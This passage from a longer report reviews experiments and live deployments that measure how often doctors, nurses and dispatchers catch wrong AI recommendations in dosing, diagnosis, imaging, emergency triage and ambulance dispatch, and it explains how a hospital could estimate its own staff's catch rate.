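The AI's doses came with four explanations. One listed the patient data that most influenced the recommendation, and another gave the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. A third compared the recommended dose with alternatives, and the fourth showed similar cases from the training data. Developers hope doctors who doubt a recommendation will use explanations like these to find out what is wrong with it.

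To test this, the Imperial researchers had the doctors wear eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the 19 doctors whose recordings were usable. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so the doctors apparently noticed that something was wrong.

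But the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommended doses. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. In their full report on the simulation, Festor and colleagues write that doctors looked back at the chart and monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors may have recognized an obviously wrong dose by comparing it with the one they had just prescribed, in which case they didn't need an explanation.

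The experiment is only weak evidence that explanations are useless. Fixations on them rose by about a quarter, but 19 doctors were too few to tell whether the rise was real. The doctors saw all four explanations at once, so one of them might have worked better alone. Explanations could also matter more for subtle errors, which the experiment did not include.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether its nurses use a triage tool's explanations by asking if they like them.

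### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

A randomized trial in Pakistan had a less comforting result. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to see the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the answers on the possible diagnoses,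 the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors who saw only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who saw some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group came with unaltered advice. If doctors in the second group did as well on those cases as the first group, their first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That figure includes doctors who never saw the advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% performed like the first group, the doctors who read wrong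 advice chose the right diagnosis about half the time.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. On this view, the result shows the harm done by bad advice rather than a special tendency to trust machines. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups got their advice from the same software.

A third group, given the same three errors word for word as the opinion of a senior colleague, could settle the question. If its scores fell as much as the ChatGPT group's, the drop would not be due to automation. If they fell less, the difference would measure automation bias. A fourth group, given no advice, would show how well doctors do alone, and so whether the wrong advice made them worse or merely failed to help.

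*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

The source of wrong advice makes no difference to a misdiagnosed patient, but it matters for prevention. If doctors defer to advice in general, a course on the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem, and a nurse who escalates a case to a confident but mistaken senior doctor may be misled in the same way.

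The trial also doesn't show that the 20-hour course was useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost more.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes an American trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish whether the physicians had prompted the model badly or dismissed its correct suggestions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but a newer model would not help a doctor who rejects its sound advice.

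### Radiologists and a suggested category

In the best-known earlier benchmark, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories help determine what happens to the patient next. The researchers had chosen the system's suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

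| Readers | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the advice was correct. With wrong advice, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely to be right as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time. These very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

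The last column is closer to *d* in the break-even formula, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers replace with right decisions. It is not a catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one counted as wrong. The readers may therefore have rejected more bad advice than the column suggests.

The study also had no unaided readings, so the drop in inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If these readers would have been right 60% of the time on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, right advice raised it by about 40 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 20.

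A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI and once without. For scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 ratings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false alarms changed the judgment of inexperienced readers, but 30 ratings per group are too few to establish that very experienced readers are immune.

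### When the software misses something

When AI misses a cancer, it gives the doctor nothing to check, unlike when it recommends a wrong dose or raises a false alarm. Sánchez also reports a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the fall may be smaller in practice.

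The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is the opposite of the Imperial result, where unsafe doses attracted attention. An absurd dose is itself a warning, but software that flags nothing may reassure a reader.

Tools that issue an alert only when their triage level differs from the nurse's could have the same effect. When no alert appears, the nurse may become more confident in a wrong level than she would have been without the software.

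### Decisions about injured children against the clock

The closest experiment to triage concerns the treatment of badly injured children. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six American hospital systems worked through 12 cases online. In each case, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds on a child's injuries and vital signs. When it ended, they had 30 seconds on a countdown clock to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, an operation for a brain injury, or any of several other emergency treatments.

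Three cases came with no AI support and three with a display that summarized the findings. The other six had the display plus recommendations on transfusion and brain surgery, which appeared only when the report ended. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations. The researchers made three of them wrong, choosing borderline cases so that the errors would be realistic. The analysis leaves out one participant who had trouble playing the videos.

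Timing had a large effect. In about a third of decisions, the clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. They saw 71 wrong recommendations and gave the right answer in 36 of those cases (a catch rate of 51%), the wrong answer in 34, and no answer in one. They also saw 203 sound recommendations and gave the wrong answer in 69 of those cases (a false override rate of 34%).

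It would be easy to read the 34 wrong answers as deference to the software, but most were not. The clinicians' answers before and after the wrong recommendation appeared show what happened:

| Answer before the wrong recommendation | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 29 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 26 |
| None yet | 6 | 6 |

Only two clinicians' decisions went from right to wrong. In 26 cases the clinician had already made the same mistake as the software, whose advice then appeared to confirm it. These were borderline cases, difficult for both people and software. A reviewer who tends to make the same errors as the software can't catch many of them, and asking these clinicians to trust it less would not have helped.

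With good advice, the clinicians corrected 15 wrong answers and left 51 unchanged. Good advice therefore changed answers in roughly a quarter of the cases where it could have helped, while bad advice did so in about one in 16 of the cases where it could have done harm. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, by contrast, people reversed more than half of their answers when a robot disagreed at random. The trauma clinicians may have been more resistant because they were experts working on a familiar kind of problem.

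The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when clinicians received AI recommendations as when they had no AI support. The recommendations can't account for all of this difference, because the answers clinicians settled on before the report ended, when no recommendation had yet appeared, were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 56% of the time in the cases without AI.

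The clinicians would have done better still by following every recommendation they saw. Their final answers were right in 61% of those cases, whereas the recommendations were right in 74%. The researchers chose the accuracy of the "software" in advance, so this result doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the clinicians. It does fit the earlier inequality, which shows that with a catch rate of 51% and a false override rate of 34%, review reduces total errors only if the software is right less than about 60% of the time.

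Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried that rejecting the AI's advice in a real emergency could damage their team's trust or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident thought it might be harder to go against the AI in real time, because a junior doctor would assume its training reflected the best standard of care.

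### What time pressure changes

Every case in the trauma study was timed, so the study cannot show how time pressure affected the catch rate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested that effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with help from a real AI model. Half the images in each round had a ten-second limit. The model was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

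AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But it worsened slightly more decisions than it improved around the 25% threshold, the share of tumor cells that one type of genetic test requires. Of 560 estimates with AI, 29 moved from the wrong side of this threshold to the correct side in agreement with the model, and 38 moved from the correct side to the wrong one.

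Those 38 reversals are 7% of all the estimates made with AI. This is much smaller than the losses in the mammography study, but it measures something different. The estimates include those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start, so the 7% does not mean that pathologists catch 93% of errors. Some of the reversals may also have nothing to do with AI, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks apart.

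There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the time limit, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried. If the same is true of triage, rushed nurses may not accept wrong triage levels more often, but the levels they choose may be further from the right ones. With only 19 cases in each condition, this finding is tentative and worth testing in a larger experiment.

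### Why the results differ

The size of the error probably explains much of the difference in catch rates. The intensive care doctors caught 83% of extreme errors, and the trauma clinicians caught 51% of borderline ones. To predict its own catch rate, a hospital would have to know how often its software makes each kind of error. If a fifth of the errors were extreme and the rest borderline, these two rates would give an overall catch rate of about 57%.

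It may also matter whether the doctor had already reached a decision. At Imperial, all the doctors had prescribed a dose before they saw the AI's. Most of the trauma clinicians had answered before the recommendation arrived, and those who had answered correctly nearly always kept their answer. Those who had not yet answered split evenly between right and wrong. The radiologists in the mammography study did far worse, and they had the AI's category available when they made their assessments. Mastrianni and colleagues cite two experiments on laypeople in which time pressure made participants stick to whichever came first, the AI's prediction or their own answer.

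These experiments also differed in the task, the specialty and the size of the error, so they don't prove that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects doctors. The pathologists had judged every image two weeks earlier, yet they still moved their estimates about halfway toward the AI's.

In the mammography and brain scan studies, wrong advice swayed experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. Pathologists with more years in the field also relied less on the AI. At Imperial, experience made little difference to how many unsafe doses the doctors stopped, perhaps because a junior doctor can recognize an extreme dose as easily as a senior one. A hospital that relies on override should therefore worry most about inexperienced staff who face subtle errors, and both are likely to be common on the night shift.

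The software in these experiments was also wrong very often, in a quarter of the trauma recommendations, 30% of the later mammograms and a third of the sepsis cases. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the cases in one group. Sánchez considers the mammography study's error rate far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Such a rate is more plausible for triage, since the best language model in Thessaloniki disagreed with the physicians in 38% of cases.

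If triage software becomes much more accurate, its errors will be harder to study and perhaps harder to catch. A nurse who sees a wrong recommendation every few minutes has a reason to keep checking, but one who sees a single error in 50 patients may stop. Researchers use high error rates partly because testing low ones requires many more decisions. At an error rate of 2%, they would need 5,000 decisions to observe 100 errors, and the Imperial experiment had 228 decisions in total.

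### What the experiments leave out

No published experiment seems to have given triage nurses deliberately wrong urgency levels and counted how many they rejected. Most studies of triage by language models test the software alone, as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* did.

Suitable cases for such an experiment already exist. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* used written cases based on 124 patients from one day at a German emergency department, and two experienced triage instructors rated each case independently. Another team could give nurses two minutes for each case like these, with advice that is one or two triage levels off in some cases and no advice in others. The results would show how often nurses catch errors of each size and how well they triage alone. But written cases would leave out visible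 signs such as mottled skin, and nurses who can see the patient may catch more errors.

None of the experiments involved scarce resources. Doctors considered each patient separately, so rejecting sound advice about one patient took nothing away from another. Doctors choosing between two patients for one ventilator might examine a recommendation more carefully because the stakes are higher, or they might gladly defer to the software.

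The participants also used the software only briefly, usually for about an hour. Nurses will use a triage tool for years, and their own skills may change in that time. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. A change in the patients or the season could explain the fall. If it was a loss of skill, experiments on people who are new to a tool will overestimate how well they catch its errors later.

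Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the measures used in this kind of research, such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, miss many of the ways AI helps or fails clinicians. They call for more realistic studies. For example, an emergency physician in the trauma experiment said that a recommendation that differed from their own plan prompted them to stop and think, which they considered useful even if the AI was wrong. A catch rate would not measure that benefit, but it is still the right measure for a hospital that relies on its nurses to stop dangerous recommendations, as long as the hospital measures it with its own software, staff and patients.

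The main experiments measured different outcomes, so the results in this table should not be ranked from best to worst.

| Task and participants | Size of the errors | Time pressure | Result with wrong advice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses for sepsis, 38 intensive care doctors | Extreme | None | Stopped 83%, or 92% with requests for senior help; also stopped 29% of safe advice | Invented advice; no agreed right dose |
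| Diagnosis from written cases, 44 doctors with AI training | Clinically significant | 75 minutes for six cases | Scored 14 points lower when three of six recommendations contained errors | No group with human advice, no advice or no training |
| Mammogram categories, 27 radiologists | Wrong category | Readers set their own pace | Right in 19.8% of cases (inexperienced) to 45.5% (very experienced) | No unaided readings; 30% of later advice wrong |
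| Tumor cell estimates, 28 pathology experts | Varied, from a real model | Ten seconds for half the images | 7% of all estimates went from right to wrong | Unaided estimates made two weeks earlier; few reversals |
| Emergency treatment of injured children, 35 clinicians | Borderline | 30 seconds after a spoken report | Right in 51% of cases; also wrong in 34% of cases with sound advice | Online cases; only 71 wrong recommendations seen |

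## Overrides in working emergency departments and dispatch centres

In a working emergency department, unlike in an experiment where researchers plant wrong advice, nobody knows at the time which recommendations clinicians should reject, and often nobody finds out later. Studies of live use therefore tend to report how often staff agreed with the software or how quickly patients moved through the department. A few also compare the decisions with patient outcomes.

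### TriageGO in three American departments

The fullest evidence on triage nurses comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a study of 174,648 visits to three emergency departments. It compared the six months before each department introduced TriageGO with the six months after.

According to Levin and colleagues, the tool separately estimates the probability that a patient will need critical care (meaning admission to intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery, or any hospital admission. If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. Nurses choose between those levels by the resources they expect the patient to need, so a nurse's choice of level 3 or 4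 can differ from the tool's recommendation without either being wrong about the patient.

The nurse marked whether she agreed with the recommendation and assigned her own level, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the paper at length. Nurses gave a high-urgency level to 78.8% of the patients who turned out to need critical care before the tool was introduced, and to 83.1% afterwards. At those rates, the number of such patients not given a high-urgency level would fall from 212 to 169 in every 1,000.

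The nurses achieved this while rating a smaller share of visits as urgent. Levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% of visits to 24.9%, while levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

The main weakness is that no department ran with and without the tool at the same time. Comparing six months with the next six also means comparing different seasons, and emergency departments see different illnesses in winter and summer. The three departments started on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023, so one local event can't explain the whole result, but the pandemic changed a great deal over those two years.

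The choice of outcome may also favor the tool, since its developers built it to predict critical care. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients' health after the emergency department visit. About 10,500 more patients received level 4 or 5 than would have at the old rate, and the study could have missed it if some of them got worse after going home.

The manufacturer funded the study, and Levin's co-authors include employees of the Danaher group, which owns the tool. Levin and colleagues estimate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million over the six months if most costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if each extra visit costs as much as the average one. A hospital that believes the first figure has a strong reason to value speed, and nurses slow the queue when they stop to dispute a recommendation.

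### Better nurses may simply agree more often

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while nurses who seldom agreed did worse than the tool on every measure. This does not necessarily mean that the hospital should tell its nurses to agree more.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool, so any difference between a nurse's performance and the tool's must come from the cases where they disagree. The nurses who frequently agreed with the tool therefore did better, on balance, by overriding it when they disagreed than they would have by accepting every recommendation. The other nurses would have done better by accepting everything, at least on the outcomes that the researchers measured.

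But this doesn't show that agreeing made anyone better at triage. Suppose software sorts patients into urgent and not urgent and is right 80% of the time. Two nurses never look at its screen, and their mistakes are independent of the software's. The first nurse is right 90% of the time, so she agrees with the software on 74% of patients (both are right on 72% and both wrong on 2%). The second nurse is right 60% of the time and agrees with it on 56% (both are right on 48% and both wrong on 8%). The better nurse agrees more often and outperforms the software, although it has had no influence on her.

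Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who often agreed with the software may have had greater clinical skill to begin with and known better when to accept its advice. To separate the nurses' skill from the influence of the advice, a hospital could have the software make a recommendation for every patient but show it for only half of them, chosen at random.

### Nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

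Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked triage nurses at six hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai Health System to predict, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit each adult patient. A model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits made a separate prediction for each patient.

Across 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, the nurses correctly predicted whether patients would be admitted 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), a summary for clinicians. The nurses predicted 64.8% of the admissions and the model 70.8%. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone.

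Both accuracy figures are less impressive than they sound. The published rates imply that the hospitals admitted about a fifth of these patients, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time.

The result implies that a nurse should not override such a model every time her guess differs, because accuracy would fall from the model's 85.4% to her 81.6%. If the two disagree about 150 patients in 1,000, one of them must be right about each patient, so the model is right about 94 and the nurse about 56. A useful reviewer would override the model for most of the 56 and accept its answer for most of the 94. A yes or no alone does not show which group a patient belongs to, which may be why adding the nurses' answers did not help.

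The nurses never saw the model's predictions, so the study did not test whether nurses can review a model. HealthDay's *AI might be able to ease ER overcrowding and boarding* reports that the researchers planned to put the model into the real-time workflow next. The yes-or-no format also did not record how certain a nurse was or why she gave her answer. An average over 46,912 visits could easily hide a few dozen patients for whom the nurse had noticed something decisive.

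Needing admission is also different from needing urgent treatment. A hospital will almost certainly admit a patient with a broken hip, but that patient can often wait an hour. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Staff can also fail to act when the software is right. In Copenhagen, a program listened to emergency calls and put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen when the words suggested a cardiac arrest. The program gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

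Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomized trial in which dispatchers saw half of a machine-learning program's alerts and the rest were suppressed. In the main comparison, of 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups they took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognize an arrest, some 20 seconds longer than the program took to flag it.

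In 22 calls, the dispatcher failed to recognize a cardiac arrest that the program had correctly flagged on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. That is a little harsh, since dispatchers recognized the arrest in 93% of the calls that the program flagged correctly, though usually not because of the alert.

Dispatchers in the trial also had little room to improve. The planners expected a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of the arrests, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. Across all the calls that the program processed, dispatchers recognized only 77.5% of arrests. Their rate was much higher in the trial because it included only arrests that the program had recognized, which were evidently easier for people to recognize too. Like a committee whose members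 share blind spots, a second reader helps less when it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

Most alerts were false because cardiac arrest is rare. At the rates in Copenhagen, about 660 of every 100,000 calls concern an arrest, and the program flags 85% of them, or roughly 560. It wrongly flags only 2.6% of the other calls, but that adds about 2,600 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in five is right. A dispatcher who has learned this from experience can reasonably trust the caller's answers over the screen.

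If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. The city's ambulances would have made 2.7% more journeys with lights and sirens. Cardiac arrest kills within minutes, so the extra responses are probably justified when ambulances are available, but this is doubtful when ambulances are in short supply.

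### Scarce ambulances in Sweden

A trial in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland comes closest to group review of AI triage during a real shortage of ambulances. The regions have 32 ambulances at peak hours for about half a million people, and dispatchers usually keep one free for life-threatening calls. When less urgent patients outnumber the remaining ambulances, someone has to decide which patient gets the next one.

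Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, analyzed 1,245 of these situations. In each, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen and pressed a button. A risk model scored each patient from the notes and answers that nurses had entered during the call. In a random half of cases, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if not. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance, and could choose a different patient.

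The researchers judged these choices by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level. Ambulance crews or hospital staff measured the signs later. A choice counted as right if the first ambulance went to a patient who had the highest NEWS or tied for the highest.

| Who chose the patient | Right choices |
|---|---|
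| Chance (calculated) | 55.7% |
| Staff without the model's score | 62.5% |
| Staff with the model's score | 68.3% |
| The model, if staff had always followed it (calculated) | 72.2% |

The score seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. Spangler and colleagues planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them had to include the trial in a doctoral thesis. They estimated some missing vital signs with a random procedure, and they report that rerunning it with a different starting number can change whether the main result is statistically significant. The two groups also differed in size, 660 with the score and 585 without, perhaps because dispatchers who didn't see the score tried again.

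Staff who saw the score sent the ambulance to the model's choice of patient in 80.9% of situations, compared with 54.0% for staff who did not see it. The score therefore changed about 27 choices in 100, and counting all 80.9% as deference would overstate its influence threefold.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the overrides worked. Staff rejected the model's choice in 19.1% of 660 situations, or about 126. Always following the model would have produced about 26 more correct choices. If every override either corrected an error or created one, about 50 corrected an error and 76 created one. The model was wrong in about 183 situations, so staff corrected roughly 27% of its errors. The true share is probably a little lower, because in some overrides the two patients must have tied, so the change made no difference.

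By this estimate, removing the human check would have improved the result, but there are good reasons not to act on it yet. NEWS measures vital signs, which can be nearly normal in a person having a stroke or heart attack. A nurse who insisted on sending the ambulance to that patient first would count as making a mistake. Spangler and colleagues accept that NEWS may not fully match a patient's need for an ambulance. They also hadn't planned the comparison with perfect obedience in advance. The trial included only patients whom nurses had already judged to be at low risk, so many of the "errors" may have involved small differences between patients who could both wait.

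Staff overrode the model about as often when it was confident (marked red) as when it was unsure (marked orange). They rejected its choice in 18.3% of red situations and 19.7% of orange ones, although the model was right in 78.5% of red situations and 67.4% of orange ones. Red usually means danger in triage, so some dispatchers may have thought the color showed how ill the patient was. Spangler and colleagues calculate that staff would have been right in 71.8% of situations if they had followed the model whenever it was confident and used their own judgment otherwise, almost as often as if they had followed it every time.

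The discussion between dispatcher and nurses also seems to have become shorter. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 202 seconds without the score and 96 seconds with it. A faster decision helps the patient who gets the ambulance, but it could also mean that the nurses argued less after seeing a patient marked on the screen, which would make the group a weaker check on the model.

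Over nearly four years, Spangler and colleagues found no reliable change in how often staff followed the model. Their best estimate was that the odds of staff following it fell by 2% a month, which could be chance but, if real, would more than halve those odds over the whole trial. Use fell much faster at a large emergency department that tried SHAKED, a newer kind of decision support system built on several language models. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes its introduction as safe but reports that clinicians used it steadily less over four weeks.

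### Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who ignored an alert might have disagreed with it or never noticed it. Some sepsis programs distinguish between these cases by asking clinicians to respond. For example, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors patients' records and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss suspected sepsis. It is meant to find patients with sepsis before they go into septic shock.

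*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of clinicians' responses to sepsis alerts at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Many of the patients in the other 62% did not have sepsis, so those alerts should not all be counted as wrongly overridden. The program flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that the researchers identified afterwards, so a hospital that relied on alerts alone would have missed almost one in five.

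Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it, confirmed it later or never answered. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors probably confirm alerts fastest for patients who already look septic to them, and would have treated many of these patients quickly without an alert. The same problem affects the results for TriageGO nurses who often agreed with the tool. Suchi Saria, the senior author, also founded the company that sells the system.

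### What a hospital would have to record

To estimate its own catch rate, a hospital needs a log of every recommendation, whether or not the nurse accepted it. Each entry needs the software version, the final triage level and, ideally, the level the nurse chose before seeing the recommendation. Someone then has to judge what the correct level was, and this review is the most expensive step.

Patients' outcomes are an unreliable test of whether an override was right, because treatment changes them. If the nurse's override gets Mrs Hale antibiotics early and she never needs intensive care, the software's recommendation of level 3 will look correct from her file. Two experienced nurses could judge the case more fairly by reading what was known at the desk, without seeing the recommendation or the outcome. They would need the first nurse's note about the mottled skin, or they would have the same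 incomplete information as the software.

They don't have to judge every patient. Write *O* for the number of overrides and *A* for the number of accepted recommendations. The nurses judge a random sample of each and find that the software was wrong in a share *x* of the overrides and a share *y* of the acceptances. The catch rate is then about

*O* × *x* / (*O* × *x* + *A* × *y*).

Suppose a department has 10,000 visits in a few months, with 500 overrides and 9,500 acceptances. The judges read 250 of the overrides and find the software was wrong in 150, so *x* is 60%. They read 475 of the acceptances and find it was wrong in 38, so *y* is 8%. The nurses at the desk therefore caught about 300 errors and accepted about 760, a catch rate of 28%. They also rejected about 200 of some 8,940 correct recommendations, a false override rate of just over 2%.

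A department that checked only its overrides would learn that 60% of them were justified but would miss the 760 wrong recommendations that staff accepted. With 475 acceptances in the sample, chance alone means the true catch rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 36%, and the range would be wider if the judges disagree with each other. Dangerous errors are rarer, so to estimate how often staff catch them, the department would have to sample more heavily among patients who later got worse.

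Published studies rarely give figures like these. None of the live studies described here seems to report how often staff catch wrong triage recommendations, and the 27% for the Swedish dispatchers has to be calculated from results published for another purpose. Even trials that show whether a tool changes decisions are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, found five studies of AI that supports dispatch decisions, only one of them a prospective randomized trial.

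## Changes that help reviewers catch errors

Few hospitals know how often their reviewers catch the AI's errors, so the evidence on how to improve that rate comes almost entirely from experiments with written cases. Researchers have asked reviewers to judge each case before seeing the AI's advice, withheld advice that was probably wrong, and added warnings. Most of these changes reduce one kind of error but leave another unchanged or make it worse.

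### Judging before seeing the advice

A nurse who sees the AI's suggested triage level before choosing her own may start from it and adjust too little, a tendency known as anchoring. If she enters her own level first, she can compare it with the AI's.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on 150 laypeople in Spain. Participants read about a crime, saw seven witness statements and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group saw the rating of a supposed AI system, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. In the last of three cases, the AI's rating contradicted the witnesses.

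In that case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But when the first group then saw the rating and could confirm or change it, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step. That last difference could be due to chance.

Few people accepted the wrong rating outright (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the other 76). There were only three options, so the others who answered incorrectly (32 and 35 people, respectively) must have chosen "medium". A nurse makes the same kind of compromise if the software recommends level 4 for a patient who needs level 2 and she enters level 3. The log records an override, but the patient still waits too long.

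A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements, had a similar result. Judging first made people's initial judgments more accurate, but in the three cases where the AI rating was wrong, 31.3% of that group ended up right in all three, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

Doctors can also abandon correct answers when a model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and with a language model. Using the model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. The trauma clinicians nearly always kept theirs, so a correct first judgment protects some reviewers from a model's errors much better than others.

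Agudo and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or a committee should examine differences between the person and the AI, so that the reviewer doesn't settle them alone. In their first experiment, this would have flagged the wrong rating for at least 66% of the people who judged first. But 65% of the same group also differed from the AI in at least one of the two cases where it was right, so many sound ratings would have been flagged too. An emergency department that escalated every difference could soon overwhelm its senior doctor.

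### AI first or second in diagnosis

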